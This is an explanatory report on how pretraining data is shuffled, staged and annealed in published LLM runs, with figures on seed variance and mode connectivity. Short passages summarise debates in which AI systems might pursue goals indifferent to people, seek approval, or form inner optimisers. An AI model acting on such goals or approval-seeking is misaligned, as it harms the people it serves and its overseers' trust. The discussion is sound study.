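# How shuffled frontier pretraining really is: data order, curricula and annealing stages

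## Shuffled data and why training uses it

Pretraining is the first part of building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer gathers a very large body of text (a corpus) and trains a neural network to predict it piece by piece. Within any one stretch of a run, the text comes in roughly random order, as short accounts of pretraining usually say. But developers also divide pretraining into stages, choose the order of those stages, and tend to save selected material for the end. This order could affect what the finished model knows and how it behaves. It also comes up in debates about the goals AI systems might acquire, where some writers contrast a model trained on shuffled text with an animal whose experience arrives in sequence.

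### Tokens, batches and updates

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after the first five words, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. Pretraining lowers the average loss over the corpus.

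The numbers that change are the network's weights, of which a large model has billions or trillions. For any piece of text, calculus yields the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. The list of those rates is the gradient. Gradient descent then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

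The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and developers vary it over the run.

Computing the gradient over the whole corpus would take a full pass through trillions of tokens for a single update, so developers compute each update from a batch, a small set of training sequences. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that is small by commercial standards. The run trains a model with 6 billion weights on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Each batch holds 4.2 million tokens, or about a thousand sequences, and the run makes 600,000 updates, for 2.5 trillion tokens in all. The learning rate peaks at 0.001.

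Two further phases usually follow the bulk of pretraining. In mid-training, the developer continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mixture of text. (This report counts mid-training as part of pretraining, except where it contrasts the two.) The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favour those that earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as maths and code puzzles, became a major new stage of post-training in 2025, according to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

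### What random order buys

The case for shuffling comes from statistics. Many standard results assume that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every sample comes from the same distribution and knowing one reveals nothing about the next. A shuffled corpus comes close to this. The samples in a single pass are not strictly independent, because a text already used will not come up again, but that hardly matters when each batch is a 600,000th of the corpus.

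Suppose a corpus is 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% mathematics, and a batch holds a thousand sequences drawn at random. About 200 of them will be code, give or take a dozen or so. The batch's gradient is then close to a weighted average of the web, code and mathematics gradients, with nearly the weights that the corpus has. If L(θ) is the average loss over the whole corpus at weights θ, and g is the gradient from one random batch, then

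E[g] = ∇L(θ)

On average, the batch gradient equals the gradient of the entire corpus. The typical error in a single batch's gradient shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size. Each update is therefore a noisy step towards a lower loss on the whole corpus.

Suppose the developer sorts the same corpus and trains on all the web pages, then all the code, then all the mathematics. During the code stretch, the batch gradient estimates the gradient of the loss on code alone. An update that improves the model's code can damage its French, because both depend on the same weights, and there is no French text in these batches to correct the damage. The damage can accumulate over thousands of updates, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a shuffled run, French text in the same batch or the next one counteracts it.

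How much forgetting to expect depends on how different the successive texts are. Fabre and colleagues compared a model trained on shuffled data with one trained on web snapshots in chronological order, from 2018 to 2025. The shuffled model led on general tests of language and knowledge for about half of training, but the chronological model closed the gap in the final third and finished level or slightly ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the shuffled corpus covered only 2020 to 2024. Consecutive years of the web are also very similar, so putting all the code before all the mathematics would be a much harsher test. Still, the result suggests that competent training may not require random order.

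LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that shuffling became universal because it was sufficient and mathematically convenient, although nobody had shown it to be optimal. Every update moves the weights and so changes the gradient that the next batch produces, which means that training on batch A and then B gives slightly different weights from training on B and then A. Shuffling keeps these effects but makes their directions random, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the effects all pointed the same way, their sum would grow in proportion to the number of updates. Over 600,000 updates of equal size, it would be about 775 times larger than with random directions.

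LeDoux's experiment used modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock) with a modulus of 9,973, and trained on 0.3% of the possible inputs. Two models that each saw their examples in the same order on every pass reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen sums, after 487 and 659 passes. One of those two fixed orders was random. A model that saw its examples in a new random order on every pass was at 0.30% after 5,000 passes. The result has limited implications for language models, because the effect built up over hundreds of repetitions of one sequence, and large pretraining runs go through most of their text once or a few times. It does support the more modest claim that shuffling averages out order effects but doesn't eliminate them.

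### Learners that pick their next experience

In pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect what text it is trained on next. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gives it a low probability, the update raises that probability, but the following token still comes from the text, whatever the model predicted. The next batch is also the same however well the model did on the last one. By contrast, a rat that turns left in a maze gets the smells and sounds of the left-hand passage, and what it learns there affects where it turns next.

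Several writers have based arguments on this difference, mostly in debates over whether evolution or human learning is the better guide to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) called evolution a bad analogy for AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a conjectured sudden jump in AI capabilities.) Pope noted that a generation of animals learns over billions of steps, then dies and loses what it learned, passing on only a slight shift in inherited traits.

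A commenter replied to that post with a thought experiment. You have a week to come up with a good new AI experiment. In option A, you spend it reading randomly chosen AI papers and textbooks at exactly one second per word. In option B, you read what you like, stop to think, and reread confusing passages. Option B is obviously better. The commenter took this to show that present models lack an important capacity for autonomous learning. Another participant agreed about the human reader but thought that, with current AI systems, most of the computing budget would still be better spent on next-token prediction.

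The thought experiment changes too many things at once. Option A takes away the student's choice of reading and any sensible order, fixes the pace, and forbids rereading. A student who followed someone else's good reading list would easily do better than one in option A, despite not choosing any of the papers.

Byrnes makes the most direct argument about goals in *Foom & Doom 2*. People sometimes refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become someone who craves it. In the same way, a learner that controls its own experience can protect its present goals from its future learning. A model in pretraining has no such option because it is updated on whatever batch it receives.

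Byrnes puts more weight on a second difference, which is that pretraining turns observations directly into behavior. Observing that the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to output "a". A person who watches a stranger join a queue learns something about queues and strangers, but feels no automatic urge to join. People imitate when they want to, so they may be tempted to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, or put off if someone they despise does. Byrnes infers that today's language models behave mostly as people would in similar circumstances, and that they pick up human-like desires and habits through pretraining. An AI that learned from rewards in the way Byrnes thinks brains do would not pick up those desires and habits this way, and would by default pursue its goals with indifference to people.

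Byrnes illustrates how much pretraining contributes with admittedly invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Measured in powers of ten, nearly all of that improvement comes from pretraining. Byrnes adds that this could change if reinforcement learning grows enough.

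Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from a similar picture but reach a different conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they liken a language model's training to being shut in a box and told to predict conversations between aliens, with trillions of examples to learn from. They argue that a model can predict friendly people without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, so it need not acquire human values at all. They disagree with Byrnes about whether learning to produce kind text gives a model kind motives. The pleasant manner of current chatbots is little evidence either way, because both accounts predict it.

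Karpathy's *The space of minds* contrasts the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals evolved in a dangerous, social world, which gave them drives for self-preservation, power, status and reproduction. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then encourages them to guess which task will bring a reward, and selection by user numbers favours models that seek approval. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that prediction gives a model a goal. According to erin-1919's summary in *The bitter lesson and the era of experience*, he holds that a goal must involve changing the world, which predicting the next token doesn't do. Sutton proposes building agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

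A mutation has an animal's whole lifetime to prove useful, whereas gradient descent finds the changes that would help on single examples and averages them over a large batch. The forum post *Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* therefore concludes that evolution is more likely to produce inner optimisers, which are learned processes that themselves search for ways to reach some end.

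Pope thinks the gap between brains and models is much smaller than this suggests. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope said that both mostly predict what comes next (sights and sounds for the brain, text for the model), with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning on top. On this view, GPT-4 does not have the goal of minimising its prediction error, even though that was its training objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes much the same case using evolution, which optimised humans for survival and reproduction by giving them algorithms that learn from experience. The difference Pope concedes is that brains receive rewards throughout life, while developers have mostly kept reinforcement learning for the end of training. Pope welcomed an experiment that included human preferences throughout pretraining, because it made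 models' training more like the brain's.

### Who sets the order

The comparison with animals tends to confuse whether the order is random with whether the learner chooses it. A child following a school syllabus meets material in a deliberate order that someone else has fixed. An adult who follows the footnotes from one book to the next chooses the order, which is just as far from random. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz describes people as curating their own training data, as this adult does.

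A model can train in random order on experience it selected itself. The agent that DeepMind trained on Atari games in 2015 determined through its own play which situations it met, then stored them and learned from random samples. DeepMind shuffled for much the same reason that language-model developers do. Consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical, so a batch of them would give a lopsided gradient.

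A staged pretraining run is like a school syllabus, because the developer chooses the order of the material and the model has no say in it. If the developer puts general web text first and selected mathematics last, the data is no longer in random order across the whole run. Within each stage, the batch gradient still estimates the gradient of that stage's mixture, but it is no longer guaranteed to estimate the gradient of the whole run's mixture. The model can then forget earlier data or be influenced more by recent data.

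Most of the arguments about goals are unaffected by this, because they don't depend on random order. The examples of the addictive drug, the curated reading and Sutton's learning agents are about who picks the experience, so they would apply equally to a corpus sorted by date. LeDoux's argument does depend on random order, but it is mainly about how efficiently a model learns. Pope's remark about timing is the only claim about values that depends on order. If it matters that rewards come late, then the developer's choice of sequence matters too, and calling the data "shuffled" leaves out something important.

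The developer assembles the pretraining corpus beforehand, so the model's outputs during pretraining cannot change later batches, and gradient descent cannot favour outputs for their effect on future training. This is true whether the data is shuffled, chronological or staged. Reinforcement learning in post-training gives the model's outputs some influence over later training. The developer still picks the problems, but the reward scores the model's own answers. An answer the model never tries cannot be rewarded, so the model's existing tendencies help determine which behaviours grow stronger.

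## What is shuffled in a pretraining corpus and what is not

Before a stage of pretraining starts, a developer has to turn billions of documents into a list of token sequences of equal length. Shuffling comes near the end of that process and reorders whole sequences without changing their contents. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 publishes its data and training code along with a long technical report.

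### From web page to corpus

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 starts from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. A page explaining Pythagoras' theorem that went online in 2015 and stayed up for years can appear in dozens of them. Filters first remove spam, adult content, text in languages other than English, and pages that are too short, too long or too repetitive, which reduces the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

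Three rounds of deduplication follow. The first removes exact copies, which make up about two-thirds of the remaining documents. The second removes near-copies, such as the same article under a different site header, and keeps only the most recently crawled version. The third deletes long passages that recur across the collection, leaving at least one occurrence of each. About 9.7 billion documents remain. Deduplication removes some of the natural order before any shuffling. If the author of the Pythagoras page corrected a small error in 2019, the corpus keeps the corrected page but no record that it replaced an earlier one.

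To decide how much of each kind of text to use, Ai2 then trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. The main stage of Olmo 3 has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% are web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code.

This step also brings repetition back. Ai2 had 137 billion tokens of code, but the mixture contains 409 billion, so the average piece of code appears about three times. Pages in FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, appear about four and a half times on average. Ai2 used little more than half as many tokens of general web text as it had available. If the Pythagoras page is in FineMath, the model would probably train on it four or five times in what counts as a single epoch (one pass through the data).

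### From corpus to batch

A tokeniser converts each document into a list of token numbers, with a special marker at the end. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with its own software, OLMo-core. The simplest method in OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* is "concatenate and chunk", which joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. In Olmo 3's main stage, each sequence is 8,192 tokens long. A short page shares its sequence with several others, and a cut may fall in the middle of a proof.

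OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* numbers all the sequences, shuffles the list of numbers, and works through it one batch at a time. Any sequence can land in any batch, so the shuffle is global. For the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights, 5.93 trillion tokens make about 724 million sequences, or about 1.4 million updates at roughly 500 sequences per batch. The random generator starts from a seed (a number the developer picks) plus the epoch number. The same seed on the same data gives the same order, so developers can resume an interrupted run exactly where it stopped, and researchers can change the order while holding everything else fixed.

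NVIDIA's Megatron software shuffles the documents, divides them into sequences, and then shuffles the sequences. NVIDIA's *datasets package* gives an example with five documents, each used three times, and sequences of 1,024 tokens. After the first shuffle, document 8 comes both first and second. It is 1,536 tokens long, so the first sequence holds its first 1,024 tokens, and the second holds its last 512 followed by its first 512 again.

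EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a loader of this type for its Pythia models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues note in *PolyPythias* (2025) that with this loader, a new seed changes both which documents share a sequence and when each sequence comes up. With OLMo-core's basic method, the seed changes only when sequences come up, and documents that are neighbours in the source file usually stay neighbours.

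Sources can be mixed without any randomness. When NVIDIA's loader blends several sources, it always takes the next sequence from the source furthest behind its target share. With weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter, it picks the first source, then the second, the third, and the first again. This keeps each source's share of a batch much closer to its target than random draws would.

With either method, the mixture stays about the same throughout a stage. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, charted the mixture for the Pile, the collection of English text used to train Pythia. Each source's share stayed roughly constant when the sequences were in random order. When they sorted the same sequences by word frequency, code from GitHub came disproportionately early and general web text disproportionately late.

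### Order that survives the shuffle

Inside a sequence, the tokens of a document keep their original order, and most of what a language model learns depends on this. For example, a model can learn to predict the next line of a proof only if the earlier lines come first. The model processes a whole sequence with one set of weights and can use any earlier token in it to predict the next one, whereas an earlier batch can affect a later prediction only by changing the weights.

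When a document is longer than one training sequence, it is split into pieces that a global shuffle does not keep in order. A novel of 150,000 tokens fills about 18 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which end up on average nearly 80,000 updates apart, and the model may well train on the last chapter first. OLMo-core offers a packing method that fits whole documents into sequences and splits only those longer than a sequence.

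Packing also places documents next to each other in the same training sequence. If they are unrelated, attending to the earlier ones is mostly useless and may do harm. Developers can prevent this with intra-document masking, which limits the model's attention to the current document.

Another option is to place related documents next to each other. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington proposed this in 2023 under the name in-context pretraining. Their method searches the corpus for similar documents, orders them so that each follows a related one, and packs sequences in that order. The Pythagoras page might then come just before a page on the distance formula. Using the first page would lower the loss on the second, so the model is trained to use information from one document when predicting another.

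Code works in a similar way. Files in Olmo 3's code collection average about 820 tokens, so a sequence holds about ten. If the ten come from one repository (the folder that holds a software project), the model can learn to predict a function call in one file from a definition in another. For its DeepSeek-Coder models, DeepSeek placed each file after the files it depends on. A developer can group and order files this way within each sequence and still shuffle the finished sequences.

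Shuffle buffers leave some unintended order in the data. A global shuffle needs quick access to the whole corpus, which is difficult when the data is in remote storage. A shuffle buffer instead holds a limited number of sequences, picks one at random for training, and replaces it with the next one from the stream. A copy of the OpenLM project's loader, *olm-chat-1b / open_lm /data.py*, has one buffer of 20,000 samples and another that shuffles the order of up to 2,000 shards (the files that hold the corpus).

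With a thousand sequences per batch, 20,000 samples are enough for 20 updates. If one website fills a long stretch of the stream, its pages will still arrive close together. The model can learn little from the clustering itself, because it can't see earlier batches when it processes the current one. But the weights will shift towards that website for a while, and later batches will have to correct this. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same effect on purpose. It sorts the data by a score such as quality and shuffles only within short windows, which keeps each batch varied and preserves the overall trend.

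Repeating a document gives the model more chances to learn its facts and exact wording, but the benefit falls off quickly after a handful of repeats, so Ai2 avoided repeating any part of the Olmo 3 mixture more than about four to seven times. Repetition also makes a document more likely to appear late in training. If a shuffle places every copy at random, a document that appears once has a 10% chance of falling in the last tenth of the run, while a document with four copies has a 34% chance of appearing there at least once. If models retain recent text better, they are also more likely to retain a repeated document for this reason, even though nobody put it near the end.

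### How much two random orders differ

*PolyPythias* helps show how much a model's training depends on how its data happens to be shuffled. Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 new models and added five existing Pythia models, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same 300-billion-token corpus. Models of the same size mostly developed alike and reached similar accuracy, but two of the ten 410-million-weight models had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with worse scores.

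Models with similar scores can still disagree on many individual questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 updates, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On four-choice questions with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models pick the same answer about 62% of the time. Stronger models would probably agree more, because these weak models get many questions wrong, and two models that are both wrong can pick different answers.

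*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of the same models. Between about 16 and 256 updates, the runs rapidly became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then drew apart until about update 2,000, as they started to use context, before slowly coming together again. The larger models came together faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions of common words and grammatical words converged most, while those of rare words, nouns and verbs remained more dependent on the seed. Names and specialised facts involve many rare words, so differences between runs are likely to appear there.

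Most of these runs can't isolate the effect of data order, because the seed also changes the model's initial random weights. At 160 million weights, van der Wal and colleagues also released three runs that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a study of which texts move a model towards its final weights. Literature had a stronger effect early in training, and science and technology had a stronger effect later. This pattern was broadly the same across the 18 model configurations in the study, so the general course of training seems not to depend much on the seed.

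Reshuffling the training data apparently varies the final loss about as much as changing the initial weights does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, five times for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but the results are consistent with earlier findings that almost any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

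There is less evidence for larger models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models with a billion weights that differed only in data order, and ten that differed only in initial weights. Benchmarks whose scores varied more with data order also tended to vary more between saved checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.86). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores ranged over 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints. Repeating a very large run ten times is too expensive, but the final checkpoints of one run can show which benchmarks are noisy. The correlation doesn't establish that the noise from data order is as large as the noise between checkpoints.

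In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights each differed in both data order and initial weights. Their average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, spanned 1.6 points. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used three training seeds for models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion weights, and found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.56 points. A value as low as 0.03 from three runs could easily be luck. For models of this size, about half a point seems a reasonable guess for how much an average over many tasks varies between runs, and individual tasks can vary more. Frontier models are much larger, and it is hard to infer from these runs whether they vary less.

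Published seed comparisons sometimes don't vary the data order. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a model on images and text with three seeds. Each seed changed the initial weights, but because of a gap in the code, all three runs used the same data order. The variation between the runs therefore doesn't measure the effect of reshuffling.

### Two copies of one checkpoint

Two models with equal scores may still have reached very different sets of weights. To investigate this, researchers take two copies of a partly trained network, finish training them on different random orders, and test the networks that lie between them. If the copies end with weights θ_A and θ_B, the blends are

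θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ between 0 and 1

At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two copies. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) defines the loss barrier between them as

barrier = max L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where L is the loss and the maximum is over all the blends. A barrier near zero means that the blends work about as well as the two originals, so both copies lie in one connected region of low loss. The name for this is linear mode connectivity. A high barrier means that some blend of two good networks is a bad network.

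Jonathan Frankle and colleagues ran the classic version of the test in 2020. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats it with an image classifier and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Several networks train on the same data in the same order up to a chosen point, then each continues in its own random order. The later the split, the lower the average loss along the straight line between their weights. If the split is late enough, though still well before the end of training, the loss stays low along the whole line. Early training seems to determine which region a network ends up in, and later reshuffles only move it within that region.

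Networks that share no early training usually have a loss barrier between them, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains. This doesn't prove that they have learned different things, because neurons have no fixed numbering. Neuron 5 in one network may do the job of neuron 812 in the other, so averaging the weights by neuron number combines neurons that do different jobs. If researchers realign the weights before averaging, the barrier often nearly disappears. More recent work, including *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity*, applies this realignment to independently trained language models.

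This suggests that the particular order produced by shuffling matters most near the start of pretraining. However, the image experiments made many passes over a small dataset, so the timing of the split can't be carried over directly to a language model. A low barrier also means only that the average loss stays low along the line between the two copies, which can still disagree about rare facts. Finally, both copies always trained on the same mixture, so the result doesn't show what would happen if one finished on mathematics and the other on fiction.

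### What a deliberate order has to beat

Suppose a developer trains one model on sorted data and one on shuffled data, and the sorted model scores a point higher. A second shuffled model would also have scored differently from the first. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each method gets n runs, then chance alone produces a gap between the two averages with a standard deviation of

σ√(2/n)

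With σ at 0.5 points and one run of each kind, the gap must be about 1.4 points to be two standard deviations from zero. With three runs of each kind, a gap of about 0.8 points is enough.

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat a comparison many times and measure how often a single one misleads. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) compared two mixtures of mathematics and code on a model with a billion weights, using 25 random orders for each mixture. At the highest learning rate, the average gap in loss between the mixtures was 0.0013, and the standard deviation due to order was 0.0042. A comparison with one order per mixture would have favored the mixture with the higher average loss 44% of the time. At the lowest learning rate, the error rate fell to 16.5%.

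Error bars based on the number of test questions don't cover variation between runs. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that variation was roughly twice the 3.4-point margin of error from using only 1,000 questions.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* trained 3-billion-parameter models on an artificial language of matched brackets before ordinary text. Average benchmark scores rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with the three seeds, far more than the half-point spread among models without this first step. This gain is convincing, although some of it may come from the extra data rather than its position in training. The effect on the grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, which could be chance because models without the first step differed by 1.6 points. The slight lead that Fabre and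 colleagues found for chronological data would need the same check against variation between seeds.

Deliberate ordering therefore has a meaningful effect only if the effect exceeds the spread between random orders on the same measure. Half a point may be a fair allowance for that spread in an average over many benchmarks, but how often a model lies or refuses a request could vary much more or much less from seed to seed, so that spread has to be measured separately.

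## The stages of published pretraining runs

A data loader shuffles the data within each stage, so the order of a whole run depends on the number of stages and what each contains. Several developers publish this information. The smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion weights, trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage, then on 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text, and finally on 50 billion tokens that included many long documents.

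### How the mixture changes in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* reports that web pages fall from 76% of the first stage to about 27% of the second, which Ai2 calls midtraining. Code rises from 7% to 20%, and mathematics from under 4% to 19%. Another 28% is questions with answers, instructions with responses, and the long reasoning that "thinking" models write out before they answer, all of which Ai2 deliberately kept out of the first stage. Ai2 labels about 58% of the midtraining mixture as synthetic, which mostly means that another language model wrote or rewrote it. For one of these datasets, GPT-4o mini turned posts from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions.

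About a third of midtraining is still web pages and academic PDFs, because Ai2 wanted to avoid too abrupt a change from the first stage. Most of the web pages come from the best-rated part of the collection used in the first stage, so the same page can appear in both stages. In the last stage, two-thirds of the tokens come from the midtraining mixture and the rest from long scientific PDFs, some with synthetic exercises inserted. Training sequences grow from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

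Ai2 stopped the first stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, at 5.5 trillion tokens, so training never reached the last 7% of the planned pass. Ai2 then ran midtraining twice with different seeds and averaged the resulting weights, which is the λ = 0.5 blend described earlier. The averaged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on mathematics than the two separate runs. The released model therefore combines two random orders of its midtraining data.

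### Why developers hold material back

Ai2 reserves small, valuable datasets for midtraining because they would have little impact in a stage of several trillion tokens. For example, one such dataset has 898 million tokens of conversations about solutions to maths problems. Spread over the first stage, it would make up 0.015% of the text, or about one training sequence in every 13 batches. It makes up 0.9% of the midtraining text.

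But the model trains on the same 898 million tokens either way. Moving a dataset to the end only makes it about 60 times more concentrated, so the rule makes sense only if concentrated or late data affects the final model more than the same data spread over the run. Ai2 seems to think this applies to memorisation too. It focused on removing benchmark questions from the later stages, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

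There is also a practical reason, which would apply even if position had no effect. The first stage of the 32-billion-weight model took about 44 days, and midtraining took a day and a half. No developer can repeat the long stage for every promising dataset, but the short one allows plenty of trial and error. To test a dataset, Ai2 typically trains a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of the new data plus 5 billion of web text, then compares it with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Ai2 tested 25 sources of mathematics this way, in 80 runs, and kept five of the sources. It also ran five rounds of full-length trials of the combined mixture, all while the main run was still going. Late data can also be newer. One of Ai2's midtraining sources includes pages crawled up to June 2025, five months after the cutoff for the main web collection.

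Question-and-answer data affects benchmark scores so much that using it early in training would make other sources harder to compare. Ai2 therefore puts it in the later stages, where it also prepares the model for post-training. When Ai2 included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model started producing them in its own answers. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the grading software couldn't read the answers. Ai2 removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines.

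NVIDIA's pretraining data for its Nemotron 3 models also includes text of this kind, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA based new exam-style questions on the training portions of many public datasets, and added multiple-choice questions about moral situations with worked-out reasoning. So a model can train on explicit moral judgements before post-training starts.

### Long documents

Longer sequences take more compute to train on, so developers do most of the training on sequences of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and lengthen them towards the end. In Ai2's comparison of other developers' recipes, the amount of training on longer sequences ranges from under 20 billion tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. The timing also varies. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 800 billion tokens of longer sequences before midtraining. For Qwen 2.5 and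 Qwen 3 this stage came after midtraining, and for GLM 4.5 it came after supervised fine-tuning, which is part of post-training.

Training mostly on long documents can make a model worse at short tasks. In a trial of 10 billion tokens, Ai2 found that a mixture with 66% long documents lowered scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered them by 0.8. NVIDIA used 46% long-context data for Nemotron 3 Ultra and took the other 54% from the preceding phase.

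The usual argument for random batches is weaker in these stages because each batch holds few sequences. Nemotron 3 Ultra reuses most of the settings in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), where a batch has 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens. In the long-context phase, a batch of the same total size has 24 sequences of about a million tokens. If one source supplies a fifth of the sequences, its share of a random batch would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points in the main run and about 8 points in the long-context phase. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) has a similar phase with 48 sequences per batch.

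NVIDIA also used sequences of only 4,096 tokens for 8% of the updates in this phase. These sequences included instruction-style mathematics and code to protect the model's scores on short tasks. Neighbouring batches can therefore contain quite different material by design. The phase lasts only about 1,300 updates, compared with nearly 800,000 before it.

### Plans from other developers

Nemotron 3 Ultra has a much larger late phase than Olmo 3. The model has 550 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens chosen mainly for diversity, then 5 trillion chosen mainly for quality. Its mixture changes less than Olmo 3's, with web-crawl data falling from 49% to 38%. NVIDIA held the learning rate at its peak until the switch, then lowered it to a hundredth of the peak over the last 5 trillion tokens.

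NVIDIA adopted that plan partly because the loss started to climb at around 16 trillion tokens and it could not find the cause. Engineers found that training stayed stable if they went back to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and lowered the learning rate from there, so NVIDIA did this and cut the run to 20 trillion tokens. A slower decay over 10 trillion tokens also helped in tests, and would have taken up 40% of a 25-trillion-token run. For the smaller models in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the decay took up the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens.

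NVIDIA started the long-context phase from an average of checkpoints across a window of 500 billion tokens, rather than from the last checkpoint. It chose the combination with the best balance of knowledge, mathematics and code. Averaging probably reduces the influence of the text in the final few batches of the main run.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar progression. The Qwen3 models trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages, then on about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. Alibaba also made the learning rate fall faster during this second stage. The models finished with hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768 tokens each.

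*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, with sequences that grew from 4,000 to a million tokens. DeepSeek started with small batches and enlarged them, to 75.5 million tokens for the 32-trillion-token model, so early text produced more updates per token than later text. Batch size and sequence length therefore vary with position in a run, as do the mixture and the learning rate.

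The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to *Kimi K3* (2026), in July 2026. Pretraining extended its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, then 256,000, then a million. Stage sizes are available for an earlier Moonshot model, K2.5. Moonshot trained it on text and images together for 15 trillion tokens, whereas developers conventionally add images late and in large proportions, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Two long-context stages of 500 billion and 200 billion tokens followed, according to a set of notes on that paper.

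These late stages make up 4.5% of K2.5's own pretraining. But K2.5 builds on Kimi K2, which *Kimi K2* (2025) says was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If we include that earlier run, the share falls to about 2.2%. Building on an older model also makes the overall data order less random, because all the data in the old run comes before any in the new one.

Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes an annealing stage of 300 billion tokens after 20 trillion tokens of ordinary training. SK Telecom devoted a much larger share of its run to late stages. Its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 7 trillion general tokens, followed by 1.66 trillion strictly filtered tokens and 600 billion tokens in longer sequences.

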